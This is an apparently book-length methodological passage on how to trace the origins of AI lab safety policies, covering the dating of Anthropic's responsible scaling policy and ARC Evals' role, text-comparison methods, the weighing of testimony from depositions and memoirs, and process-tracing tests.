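An investigator can often bracket the date of an undated document. For example, Senator Scott Wiener's office used the phrase "responsible scaling" to describe a Californian bill in an undated press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The release cites a TIME article of 13 September 2023, so the office published it no earlier than that. The evaluation group METR evidently cited it in a post that METR last edited on 26 October. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September, between those dates, so an investigator cannot use the release to show that the phrase was public before Anthropic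 used it.

Web pages also change after their stated dates. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, an announcement dated 27 October 2023, names six companies, but the accompanying list, with the same date, has seven. Somebody probably added the start-up Inflection later, and an archived copy would show whether they did.

A shared structure is weak evidence of copying, because two companies with the same problem may arrive at the same outline. METR's *Common elements* covers the frameworks of twelve companies, all of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards, and nobody could tell from the resemblance who copied whom. A shared unusual term is better evidence, and a shared mistake is better still, since two writers seldom make the same mistake independently. The best evidence is usually an acknowledgement by the borrower, who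 gives up credit they could have kept.

### Anthropic's policy and ARC's idea

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2023 its evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The team later became METR.

In version 1.0 of its policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of increasing AI safety levels (ASLs). Each level pairs dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they require. Models of the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever it could scale faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

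ARC Evals published its own explanation a week later, on 26 September. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous. Someone who knew only these two dates would conclude that a company invented the policy and a non-profit then explained it.

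The earlier records support the opposite conclusion. On 23 February 2023, Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would spend at least three months working directly on AI safety. He planned to start with standards under which labs would not build or deploy systems that a systematic evaluation had found too risky, and he described this as helping with work that ARC and others were already doing. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals gave a talk at an effective altruism conference in the Bay Area that year, and a podcast version, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), was released on 26 May. According to its description, the talk covered standards for scaling or deploying models "conditional on the results of those evaluations", which is the core idea of an RSP, though not under that name.

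Anthropic's first private use is harder to date. Its chief executive said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. If those months ended when the policy was published, drafting began around mid-June, after Barnes's talk and well after Karnofsky's announcement.

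Dates alone can't rule out that two groups had the same idea independently, but Anthropic's acknowledgements make that much less likely. On the first page of its policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". Six weeks later, Amodei told the UK's AI safety summit that ARC had "initially suggested" such policies. A company that wanted to look like the inventor would be unlikely to write these acknowledgements, though Anthropic may have gained some credibility from its association with an independent evaluator.

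ARC Evals also opened its 26 September post by saying that it had "been consulting with several parties" on these policies. In February 2026 Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote that he had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the basic idea and pitch it. He wrote this much later and had an interest in the subject, but his account matches what he announced in advance. The idea therefore went from ARC Evals to Anthropic privately, and Anthropic finished its document before ARC Evals finished its blog post.

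The evidence that the lab was in contact with outsiders and adopted the idea is about as strong here as it ever will be for a private company. More of the policy came from outside in some parts than in others.

| Part of Anthropic's policy | Probable source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making further scaling depend on test results | ARC, chiefly Christiano | Credits from Anthropic, Amodei and METR; Barnes's talk |
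| The ladder of safety levels | Amodei, who borrowed from US biosafety levels | His statement that he devised and proposed it |
| Tests for autonomous replication | Anthropic, with Christiano and ARC Evals | Anthropic's statement that it consulted them |
| Many of the safeguards for existing models | Commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023 | Anthropic's statement that the two overlap substantially |

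Claims about Karnofsky are weaker than claims about ARC. METR credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language". These credits are consistent with Karnofsky having done much of the pitching, but not with a philanthropist having thought up the policy and handed it to his wife's company.

In his February announcement, Karnofsky wrote that some labs already had "significant interest" in regulating themselves through safety standards. If Anthropic was one of them, ARC supplied a design to a company that was looking for one. Anthropic also credited emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US, so a full timeline would have to date those too.

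### What text comparison can catch

Reading texts for signs of copying is slow, but software can do part of it. The simplest method splits each text into overlapping three-word sequences, then divides the number of distinct sequences the texts share by the number of distinct sequences across both. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequences in common score 0.

This works well on reused wording. In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The same month, in an update for the UK summit, OpenAI (2023) promised a "Preparedness Framework". A search for either name would miss the other document. But the two descriptions share one unbroken run of 13 words and another of at least 27, which is far too much for coincidence, so they describe the same policy.

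The method does badly with paraphrase. METR's one-sentence definition of an RSP contains 42 three-word runs. The UK government's description of "responsible capability scaling", under which companies would say in advance at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause, contains 47. The ideas are almost the same, but the sentences share only one run ("what level of"), so they score 1/88, or about 1%.

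Newer tools handle paraphrase better. They use a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Such a tool would probably match METR's sentence with the government's. But it would also match sentences that two people wrote independently about the same thing, which older tools do less often.

Matching wording can also have a different cause from the one being tested. Google DeepMind's (2023) submission to the UK summit included a section headed "Responsible Capabilities Scaling". Software that tracks the spread of Anthropic's vocabulary would flag that heading, but Google DeepMind was following the UK government's list of nine areas of safety that companies had been asked about. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first.

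Similarity scores are also poor at detecting small edits that matter. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which amended a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope, and the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. This narrowed the range of thieves Anthropic undertook to stop, but almost every word of the policy stayed the same, so any similarity score would be close to 1. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

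Text comparison is most useful for narrowing thousands of pages to twenty passages for a person to read. It cannot show which of two texts came first or whether both drew on a third, and if the idea was passed on by telephone, there is no text to compare.

### Did Anthropic's policy move its competitors?

Anthropic (2026) claimed in February 2026 that its RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The same procedure applies to this claim, although it is about one lab influencing others.

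OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, 90 days after Anthropic's policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after applying safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the third frontier company with such a framework. "A few months" is therefore accurate for OpenAI but understates the gap for Google DeepMind.

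Both companies had relevant work under way earlier. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability threshold. The board's first case was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI wrote that the board had "some of the features" people discuss in connection with RSPs, though it ruled only on whether to release a model, not on whether to train one.

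By 27 October 2023, 38 days after Anthropic published its policy, Google DeepMind had a team exploring a scheme quite close to its eventual framework. Staff would place each model in a risk category before training, check during training that it was not exceeding its predicted performance, and apply the safeguards for its category afterwards. An expert committee would have to approve any relaxation. Google DeepMind did not say when the team had started. A large organisation could conceivably have read Anthropic's policy, formed a team and got that far in the time available, but it is more likely that some of the thinking predated the policy.

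Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also helped to write a related proposal. *Frontier AI regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, recommended that developers assess a model's risks before deployment and consider the results when deciding whether to release it. The proposal lacks an RSP's commitment to stop scaling at a given point. If the idea is defined loosely enough to leave out that commitment, the two companies had the idea before Anthropic published anything, but on a stricter definition they may not have.

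In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park in November. The exact day of the request is uncertain, but Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) includes answers the company sent by letter on 5 October. The request cannot explain why Anthropic's RSP exists, since the company had probably been drafting it since June. But it could explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind both described their plans in public on 26 and 27 October, especially as OpenAI called its document an update for the summit.

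Donelan told Parliament in November that "We secured the publication of the main AI companies’ safety policies", and added that she had been advocating responsible capability scaling, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Her claim to credit is true of the October documents. It is less convincing for the frameworks, because she had asked companies to describe their policies, and OpenAI adopted its framework six weeks after the summit. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul summit, which Google DeepMind (2024) welcomed as a chance to build on Bletchley. The summit deadline may well have determined when the company published.

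The government may have been a channel for ARC's ideas as well as a rival explanation for Anthropic's claim. METR said it had been consulting with "several parties", and its footnote cited discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, Wiener's office and Donelan. It did not say outright that all three had taken its advice, but Wiener's office said that it had consulted ARC on the bill. If Donelan's department had too, a British official who asked OpenAI about capability scaling was passing on ARC's idea, and OpenAI could have responded to it without considering Anthropic.

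The companies' vocabulary fits this. ARC Evals used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. Anthropic used "autonomous replication" and "self-replication" in defining ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used ARC's full phrase in October 2023. OpenAI already had direct contact with ARC, having given it early access to GPT-4 before release to test whether the model could replicate itself. In a summary of their recent work, researchers at Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that their framework followed "the approach of responsible capability scaling", the British government's term, and called it similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

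The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is a note in which OpenAI said it preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can jump without much increase in scale. This explanation suggests that OpenAI expected readers to have the other name in mind. But Anthropic's policy and ARC's post had both been public for a month by then, so the note could be a response to either.

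On this evidence, Anthropic's claim is plausible for OpenAI and weaker for Google DeepMind. A competitor's published policy must have made it harder for OpenAI to go without one, and it gave OpenAI a model to work from. But ARC, the UK government and the companies' own staff were also pushing for such policies within the same few months. An internal OpenAI draft with capability thresholds, dated before 19 September, would greatly weaken Anthropic's claim. Minutes in which OpenAI's executives discussed matching Anthropic would strongly support it.

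### A forecast made beforehand

On 26 September 2023, METR wrote that it was realistic to hope that "more than one AI developer" would have adopted a reasonably strong responsible scaling policy within a few months. OpenAI published its framework that December. More than two years later, Anthropic claimed that its policy had encouraged the others.

A prediction is stronger evidence of influence than a later claim of credit because it can turn out to be wrong. Suppose METR's forecast had an 80% chance of coming true if developers were taking up its idea, and a 40% chance if they were ignoring METR and acting for their own reasons. The likelihood ratio would then be 2. A company whose competitors now have similar policies will probably claim to have encouraged them whether or not it did. If it would make that claim 90% of the time when it had encouraged them and 80% of the time when it hadn't,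 the ratio is only about 1.1. People who claim credit afterwards can also mention only the hopes that came true.

METR's forecast was still an easy one. Anthropic had already published, so only one more company had to do so for the forecast to come true, and "reasonably strong" is open to interpretation. METR had been consulting with several parties and may have known what some of them were drafting, in which case the forecast is better evidence of its contacts than of its foresight. The wording also comes from a version of the post edited on 26 October, the day of OpenAI's update. METR links to the original, and anyone relying on the forecast should check that the sentence was there in September.

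The forecast also does not favour Anthropic over the other candidates, because an official in Donelan's department could have made the same prediction with equal confidence. Amodei said on 1 November 2023 that Anthropic wanted to encourage a "race to the top" in such frameworks, which shows that the company already had this aim by then. But OpenAI had announced its plans six days earlier, and Amodei did not say who would follow or by when.

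### What the 2026 reversal shows

A timeline should also record when a lab drops an idea. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to put in place whatever others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The new version drops the general promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind, which had been in place for two years and five months. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause if it sees fit.

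Anthropic gave three reasons. Test results were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they gave only weak support for industry-wide action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change, which he had been pressing for since February 2025, a month after he joined the company full-time. He said the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could oblige the company to stop, perhaps for years, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model was. He did not think a pause by one company would help, since some competitors would take advantage of it. He also argued that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and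 that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the people who designed RSPs.

Readers who objected asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it, and whether the first lab to back down was encouraging the others to follow. One commenter wrote that he had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises, and was sadder that Karnofsky was, in his view, shirking responsibility over government regulation, as he thought Amodei had been doing for some time. Karnofsky replied that this revision had taken a year of hard work, so the company could hardly change its policy at will. As for encouraging other labs to back down, he thought that no frontier company would slow down much because of such a policy, and that it was better to admit this early.

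If ARC's advice shaped the policy Anthropic adopted in September 2023, Anthropic's later reversal doesn't change that. But the reversal does help to show how deep the influence went. It was deepest where Anthropic could comply without halting development. Anthropic built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it credits the RSP with pushing it to do so. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the policy. Where compliance might have meant halting development, Anthropic rewrote the requirement before it applied. Nobody can now observe whether it would have kept its promise, but it withdrew the promise as a possible halt came nearer, which is some evidence that it would not have.

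The change is smaller when measured against what METR proposed in its 2023 post. METR suggested that developers write in an exception for a company that thought its competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. Such a company could continue scaling in some scenarios if it openly admitted that doing so was no longer safe. Karnofsky has said that he always expected the first policy to be revised, and that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known how hard it would be to change. On that account, Anthropic's original text was more rigid in practice than at least one of its outside advocates had intended, and version 3.0 brought it closer to his view.

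## Testimony: interviews, memoirs and sworn statements

Dated documents can show when a lab adopted an idea, but they seldom show why. To learn why, investigators mostly depend on the people involved, who describe their decisions in interviews, in books and in court. These people know things nobody else does, but they also have reputations, shares and friendships to protect, and some are recalling conversations from more than ten years ago.

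### What speakers risk and what they gain

Testimony deserves more trust when the speaker is likely to suffer for misleading people, and less when the speaker would benefit from a particular answer. The table ranks the main kinds of testimony on that basis, strongest first.

| Kind of testimony | What the speaker risks by misleading people | What the speaker may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Prosecution for perjury; contradiction by documents and other witnesses | A better result in the lawsuit |
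| Named source in a journalist's book | Contradiction by the journalist's other sources | A flattering portrait |
| Anonymous source in a journalist's book | Very little, if the journalist keeps the secret | Revenge, or a kinder version of events |
| Memoir | Embarrassment if former colleagues object | Sales and a place in history |
| Podcast interview | Little, since few hosts have documents to hand | Publicity for a company, book or cause |
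| Company retrospective | Complaints from staff who remember it differently | Customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators |

The ranking is only a starting point, because a specific remark on a podcast can be better evidence than an evasive answer under oath.

A deposition is testimony given under oath before a trial, in which lawyers for each side question the witness. The follow-up questions are often more useful than the oath. Before Altman's firing, Sutskever had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising Altman, assembled from screenshots and anecdotes. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo asking where the items had come from. Sutskever nearly always named Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer. Murati had heard one story, about Altman's previous job, from a colleague, and Sutskever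 had not checked it with that colleague. Few podcast hosts would have had the memo or the time to go through it.

Lawyers also restrict what a witness says. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to reveal what his stake in OpenAI was worth, although he confirmed that he still had one and that its value had risen since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He often said that he did not remember, which is very hard to disprove. Perjury covers only statements that the speaker knows to be false, so a witness under oath is more likely to be sincere but may still misremember.

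Journalists can combine accounts from dozens of witnesses, and can promise anonymity to employees who would otherwise fear losing their jobs for speaking. But readers cannot judge an unnamed source's motives, or tell whether two unnamed sources heard the story from the same person. Descriptions of what somebody was thinking need particular care. In March 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal described Sutskever's state of mind around Altman's firing. When Eddy read him two sentences from the article, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Hagey for it. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a time when the board might agree to replace Altman. But he said he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, whereas Hagey wrote that he had expected them to cheer.

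Memoirists can describe options they considered but never mentioned to anyone. However, they also know how everything turned out, and may remember a lucky guess as a plan. Karnofsky's account of how responsible scaling policies began has this weakness, so his February 2023 announcement is a useful check on it.

Podcast interviews are most useful when the speaker gives a detail that someone could disprove. In May 2024 Toner said that OpenAI's board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). An email telling the directors about ChatGPT before the launch could refute that, whereas an executive's claim that the company has always cared deeply about safety is too vague to refute this way.

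When a company writes about its own past, it usually gives reasons it is happy to make public, but private messages can contain different ones. Willison reproduces an October 2022 email, made public in Musk's lawsuit, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware. He wanted to do this before the rival company Stability or someone else did, and he thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. A blog post about the same plan would probably have mentioned the benefits to developers and left out the effect on new efforts' fundraising.

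Legal pressure affects every kind of testimony. In December 2023 Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Some departing employees also sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company and may forbid them to mention the agreement. Their praise is weak evidence, since they were not free to criticise the company. An interviewer should ask early whether anything limits what the person can say, and should note a refusal to answer.

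### Statements against interest

American federal courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some statements against interest, which are so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. Historians reason in much the same way.

A denial of outside influence is weak evidence when almost everyone would give one, whether or not it was true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive who took an idea from outsiders would admit it 20% of the time, and that one who didn't would wrongly credit them 5% of the time. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 20% estimate of influence to 50%. A denial has a ratio of 80 to 95, or about 0.84, which lowers the same estimate only to about 17%.

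Sutskever made a statement against interest when he conceded that his memo relied on second-hand knowledge and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people it named. This made him look careless about one of the most serious decisions of his career, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. Anthropic's acknowledgement that ARC first suggested responsible scaling policies is also a statement against interest, though it harmed the company less.

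Whether a statement is against someone's interest depends on the audience. The forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* drew a correction, apparently from Tallinn himself, saying that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Most investors would want credit for backing DeepMind at the start, but Tallinn gives money to reduce the risks of AI, and some of the people he works with think DeepMind helped start a dangerous race. He may prefer them to see his role as small. Share records could settle how large his role was without anyone having to guess at his motives.

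### How to interview powerful people

Political scientists who interview ministers, officials and lobbyists often ask for the order of events before asking about influence, and this approach also suits interviews about AI labs. An interviewer who begins with "How much did METR influence your policy?" implies that it did, and a polite executive may agree. It is better to ask when the executive first saw a draft, who had written it, who objected and what changed in the next version. If outsiders mattered, the executive should mention them without prompting.

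Showing witnesses documents can help them remember events, but it can also influence what they remember. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Eddy complained that Musk's lawyers had given him exhibits with passages already highlighted. An interviewer should hear the witness's whole account before showing them an unmarked copy of the memo or email.

Asking people what other options they had brings out motives they tend to omit. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, gave an example in a talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. While Hassabis was negotiating the sale of DeepMind to Google, he had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, mainly to have a second option and to hurry Google along. An interviewer who asked only why he chose Google might have heard about computing power but not about the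 dinner.

People who lost the argument are often the best witnesses, since they remember the objections and have no success of their own to justify. Mallaby also described how the head of DeepMind's protein-folding team thought Hassabis's goal was impossible. Hassabis replaced him, and the next leader succeeded. The story flatters Hassabis, and the man he replaced would be well placed to say whether the disagreement was that simple. For a responsible scaling policy, the equivalent witness would be a manager who argued against adopting one.

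To count independent sources, an investigator should trace each account back to whoever saw the event. Three people who all heard a story from Murati count as roughly one source. Sutskever told Eddy that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", and second-hand accounts in books about AI labs are worth treating the same way.

### Who got DeepMind its first money?

The story of DeepMind's first funding has appeared in several books and articles, so it seems to have plenty of sources. One version credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very influential writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, with helping to start the lab.

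According to Mallaby's talk, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a 2010 conference in San Francisco for people who expected AI to transform the world. Hassabis talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, which Thiel also played, and didn't mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, heard the pitch and invested $2 million for half the company.

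Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, covered the same events in his book *Genius Makers* (2021). According to *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021), he had the idea for the book in 2016, so anyone he interviewed for it was recalling events from at least six years earlier. He later co-wrote a history for the Times, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Business Insider (2023), which took its version from the Times, places the chess conversation at a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis told the Times, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year".

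These accounts agree on the investor and the chess but differ slightly on where the conversation took place. Hassabis appears to be the source for all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two years before Metz's book, he described in DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) how chess had helped him raise money, and Podchaser lists that series as commissioned by DeepMind. He gave the Times its quotation. Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Only Thiel can say whether the remark about bishops and knights affected his decision.

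Long access to a subject can bias a biographer. Ahmed (2026), writing in Fortune about Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, asked what a chief executive should try to get out of having a book written about them. Mallaby told his audience that colleagues at Hassabis's first company had called Hassabis "the Jedi" because he could make people believe things. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm, criticizes Mallaby for blaming Google for DeepMind's later troubles and for being too kind to Hassabis. The biography also came out while Hassabis still ran the lab. He handed over day-to-day control in August 2026 (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026), and former subordinates may now speak more freely.

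In Mallaby's book, as the Millicosm post summarises it, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby left Legg and Yudkowsky out when he told the story in his talk, probably just to shorten it for a general audience. But retellings often drop intermediaries this way, leaving a story about the founder's own cleverness. If Mallaby heard about the introduction from Legg or Yudkowsky, his account of it is independent of the chess story and therefore more valuable, and Legg would have had little reason to invent a debt to Yudkowsky.

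It is reasonable to believe that a conference for AI enthusiasts brought the parties together and that Yudkowsky made the introduction, but the claim that he persuaded Thiel to invest would need testimony from Thiel or from Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm. In a podcast that Shortform (2026) summarises, Mallaby gave Nosek much of the credit for championing the deal. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, says that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was such a contrarian bet, and that he stopped investing by late 2012, when AI had become too expensive and mainstream for him. A founder who had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel might also have found another way to do it.

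### Did OpenAI's directors want to merge with Anthropic?

In the deposition, Sutskever described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He dated it to 18 or 19 November 2023, the weekend after the firing. By his account, Toner told the other directors about it on a board call, and they then held a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's side expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

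Toner disputed this on social media soon after the transcript came out. In the reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she said she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed that any other directors had supported a merger.

Toner and Sutskever agree that the call took place, and their accounts conflict less than the headlines implied. Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, although Marketing AI Institute reported that he had identified her as suggesting the merger. Unless phone records or messages from that weekend contradict it, Toner's account of who set up the call is the better evidence, because she is describing her own actions.

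Whether the other directors were supportive is harder to settle. Sutskever was under oath, but he was recalling a hectic weekend almost two years earlier and judging other people's attitudes. Someone who hated the idea could easily have mistaken a colleague's calm questions about how a merger would work for enthusiasm. He also had a valuable stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyer was trying to connect Toner with a competitor. He had once supported removing Toner from the board. Toner was not under oath, and she has an obvious reason to deny wanting to hand the company to a rival.

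The best next step would be to ask the other two independent directors, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, what each of them said on the call, separately and before showing them either account. Accounts from the Amodeis and any minutes would also help, but more press coverage would not. The Information also reported the merger talks, but it relied on the same deposition.

The talks began after the decision to fire Altman, so they would not show that Anthropic influenced it, even if Sutskever is right on every point. When Eddy asked him whether any director had heard from Anthropic during November, Sutskever said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive.

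### Anthropic's founders and effective altruism

Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the term, which she thought was somewhat outdated. Her brother has also distanced himself from the movement. But she is married to Karnofsky, and Nolan reports that many of Anthropic's early employees came from the movement.

A link to the movement has become damaging. In September 2026, Forlini reports, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Two months later Anthropic sold shares to the public. Almost any executive in that position would play down the connection, so a denial made then would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The attacks came too late to explain what Amodei said in 2025, but the movement's reputation was already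 poor by then because its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone to prison for fraud. An investigator should always check how a denial would have benefited the speaker on the day they made it.

The denial may also be true and still be weak evidence about influence. A person can reject a label and dislike the people who use it, yet still have taken several ideas from them. Equally, someone can marry an effective altruist without consulting him about company policy. Critics also have an incentive to exaggerate, since calling Anthropic an effective altruist project is an easy way to attack it in Washington.

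Before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, nobody had much reason to hide a connection to the movement. Each founder's own pledges, donations, forum posts and conference talks from that period would be better evidence of how close that founder was to it. The backgrounds of early employees are less useful here because they mostly show whom the lab hired.

### Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky

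Yudkowsky had spent years warning that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could kill everyone. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

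The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes the part about OpenAI as simple credit. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, read the whole remark as a retort, because Yudkowsky had been criticising AI developers on the same site two months earlier. The remark could also have been strategic, since telling a prominent critic that he did more than anyone to speed up AI suggests he is partly responsible for it and makes his warnings look counterproductive.

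These motives can coexist, and a tease generally works better when it is partly true. Giving someone else credit for OpenAI is also mildly against a founder's interest. But Altman would have enjoyed the irony whether Yudkowsky's role was large or small, so we can't tell from the remark how large it was.

The remark's three factual claims deserve different amounts of trust. Altman knows first-hand what got him interested in AGI. He also knows first-hand about the decision to start OpenAI because he took part in it, though "critical" could describe anything from a decisive argument to an essay he had read. He had no part in DeepMind's first funding and must have heard about it from someone else, so a writer who cites both Altman and Mallaby for Yudkowsky's introduction may be citing the same account twice.

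Emails from 2015 would be a better guide to why OpenAI began. Mallaby said in his talk that Musk had just failed to buy DeepMind and that Altman suggested starting a rival to Google. He also said that in emails released through Musk's lawsuit, the founders told each other that they were virtuous and Google was not. Someone could search those emails for Yudkowsky's name. If Altman or Musk used his arguments to justify starting a lab, the compliment was accurate, even if it was also barbed. If he hardly appears, the founders may still have absorbed his ideas through other writers, but the claim that he was "critical" would be much harder to defend.

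## Weighing the evidence against rival explanations

Most evidence about a decision fits more than one explanation. An investigator who looks only for signs of outside influence can find many emails, dinners and friendly remarks that would also have occurred if the lab had acted for other reasons. Political scientists guard against this with process tracing, which tests a causal claim within one case by checking for the evidence that it and rival explanations should each have left. Collier (2011) stresses in *Understanding Process Tracing* that researchers must describe each stage of a case accurately before they try to explain how one stage led to the next.

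### How process tracing works

1. State the claim and at least one specific rival.
2. Work out what traces each explanation should have left, and when.
3. Search as hard for the rival's traces as for the claim's.
4. Weigh each find by asking how much more probable it is under one explanation than under the other.

Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, divide process tracing into seven steps and want researchers to finish five before collecting any evidence. In those five steps, researchers write down the hypotheses, draw up a timeline, mark the moments that could have changed the result, identify what else could have happened at each one, and say where that would have led. The order matters because someone who has already read a lab's emails can easily believe they would have predicted their contents.

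The rival explanation has to be specific because "the claim is false" doesn't predict any particular evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, use the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove could easily be there even if its owner is innocent when the only other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who might want to frame the owner, but an innocent explanation is much less likely when the only other suspect is a total stranger. Similarly, if outside critics didn't cause a lab to delay a model, the cause might have been a lawsuit, a software bug or a shortage of chips, and each of these would leave different records.

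### The four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test in 1997, and Collier's article explains how they work. *Straw-in-the-wind* evidence makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. A claim must pass a *hoop* test to stay under consideration, but passing does not confirm it. A *smoking gun* strongly supports a claim, but a claim can be true without one. A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

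Suppose a lab postpones a model by two months. The claim is that a non-profit's report on the model's dangers persuaded the chief executive to wait, and the rival explanation is that a supplier delivered chips late. The table gives an example of each test, with invented probabilities. The last two columns give the likelihood ratios for the claim against the rival.

| Test | What the investigator looks for | Chance of finding it if the report persuaded her | Chance if the chips were late | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
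|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | She follows the non-profit's director on social media | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | The report reached her before she decided | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | She emailed a friend that the report had changed her mind | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | Full minutes of the decision cite the report and confirm that the chips had arrived | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

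Finding that the report reached her barely doubles the odds of the claim, but finding that it did not would cut them to a tenth. Finding the email would multiply the odds by 20, while not finding it would lower them only a little, since most people do not write such emails.

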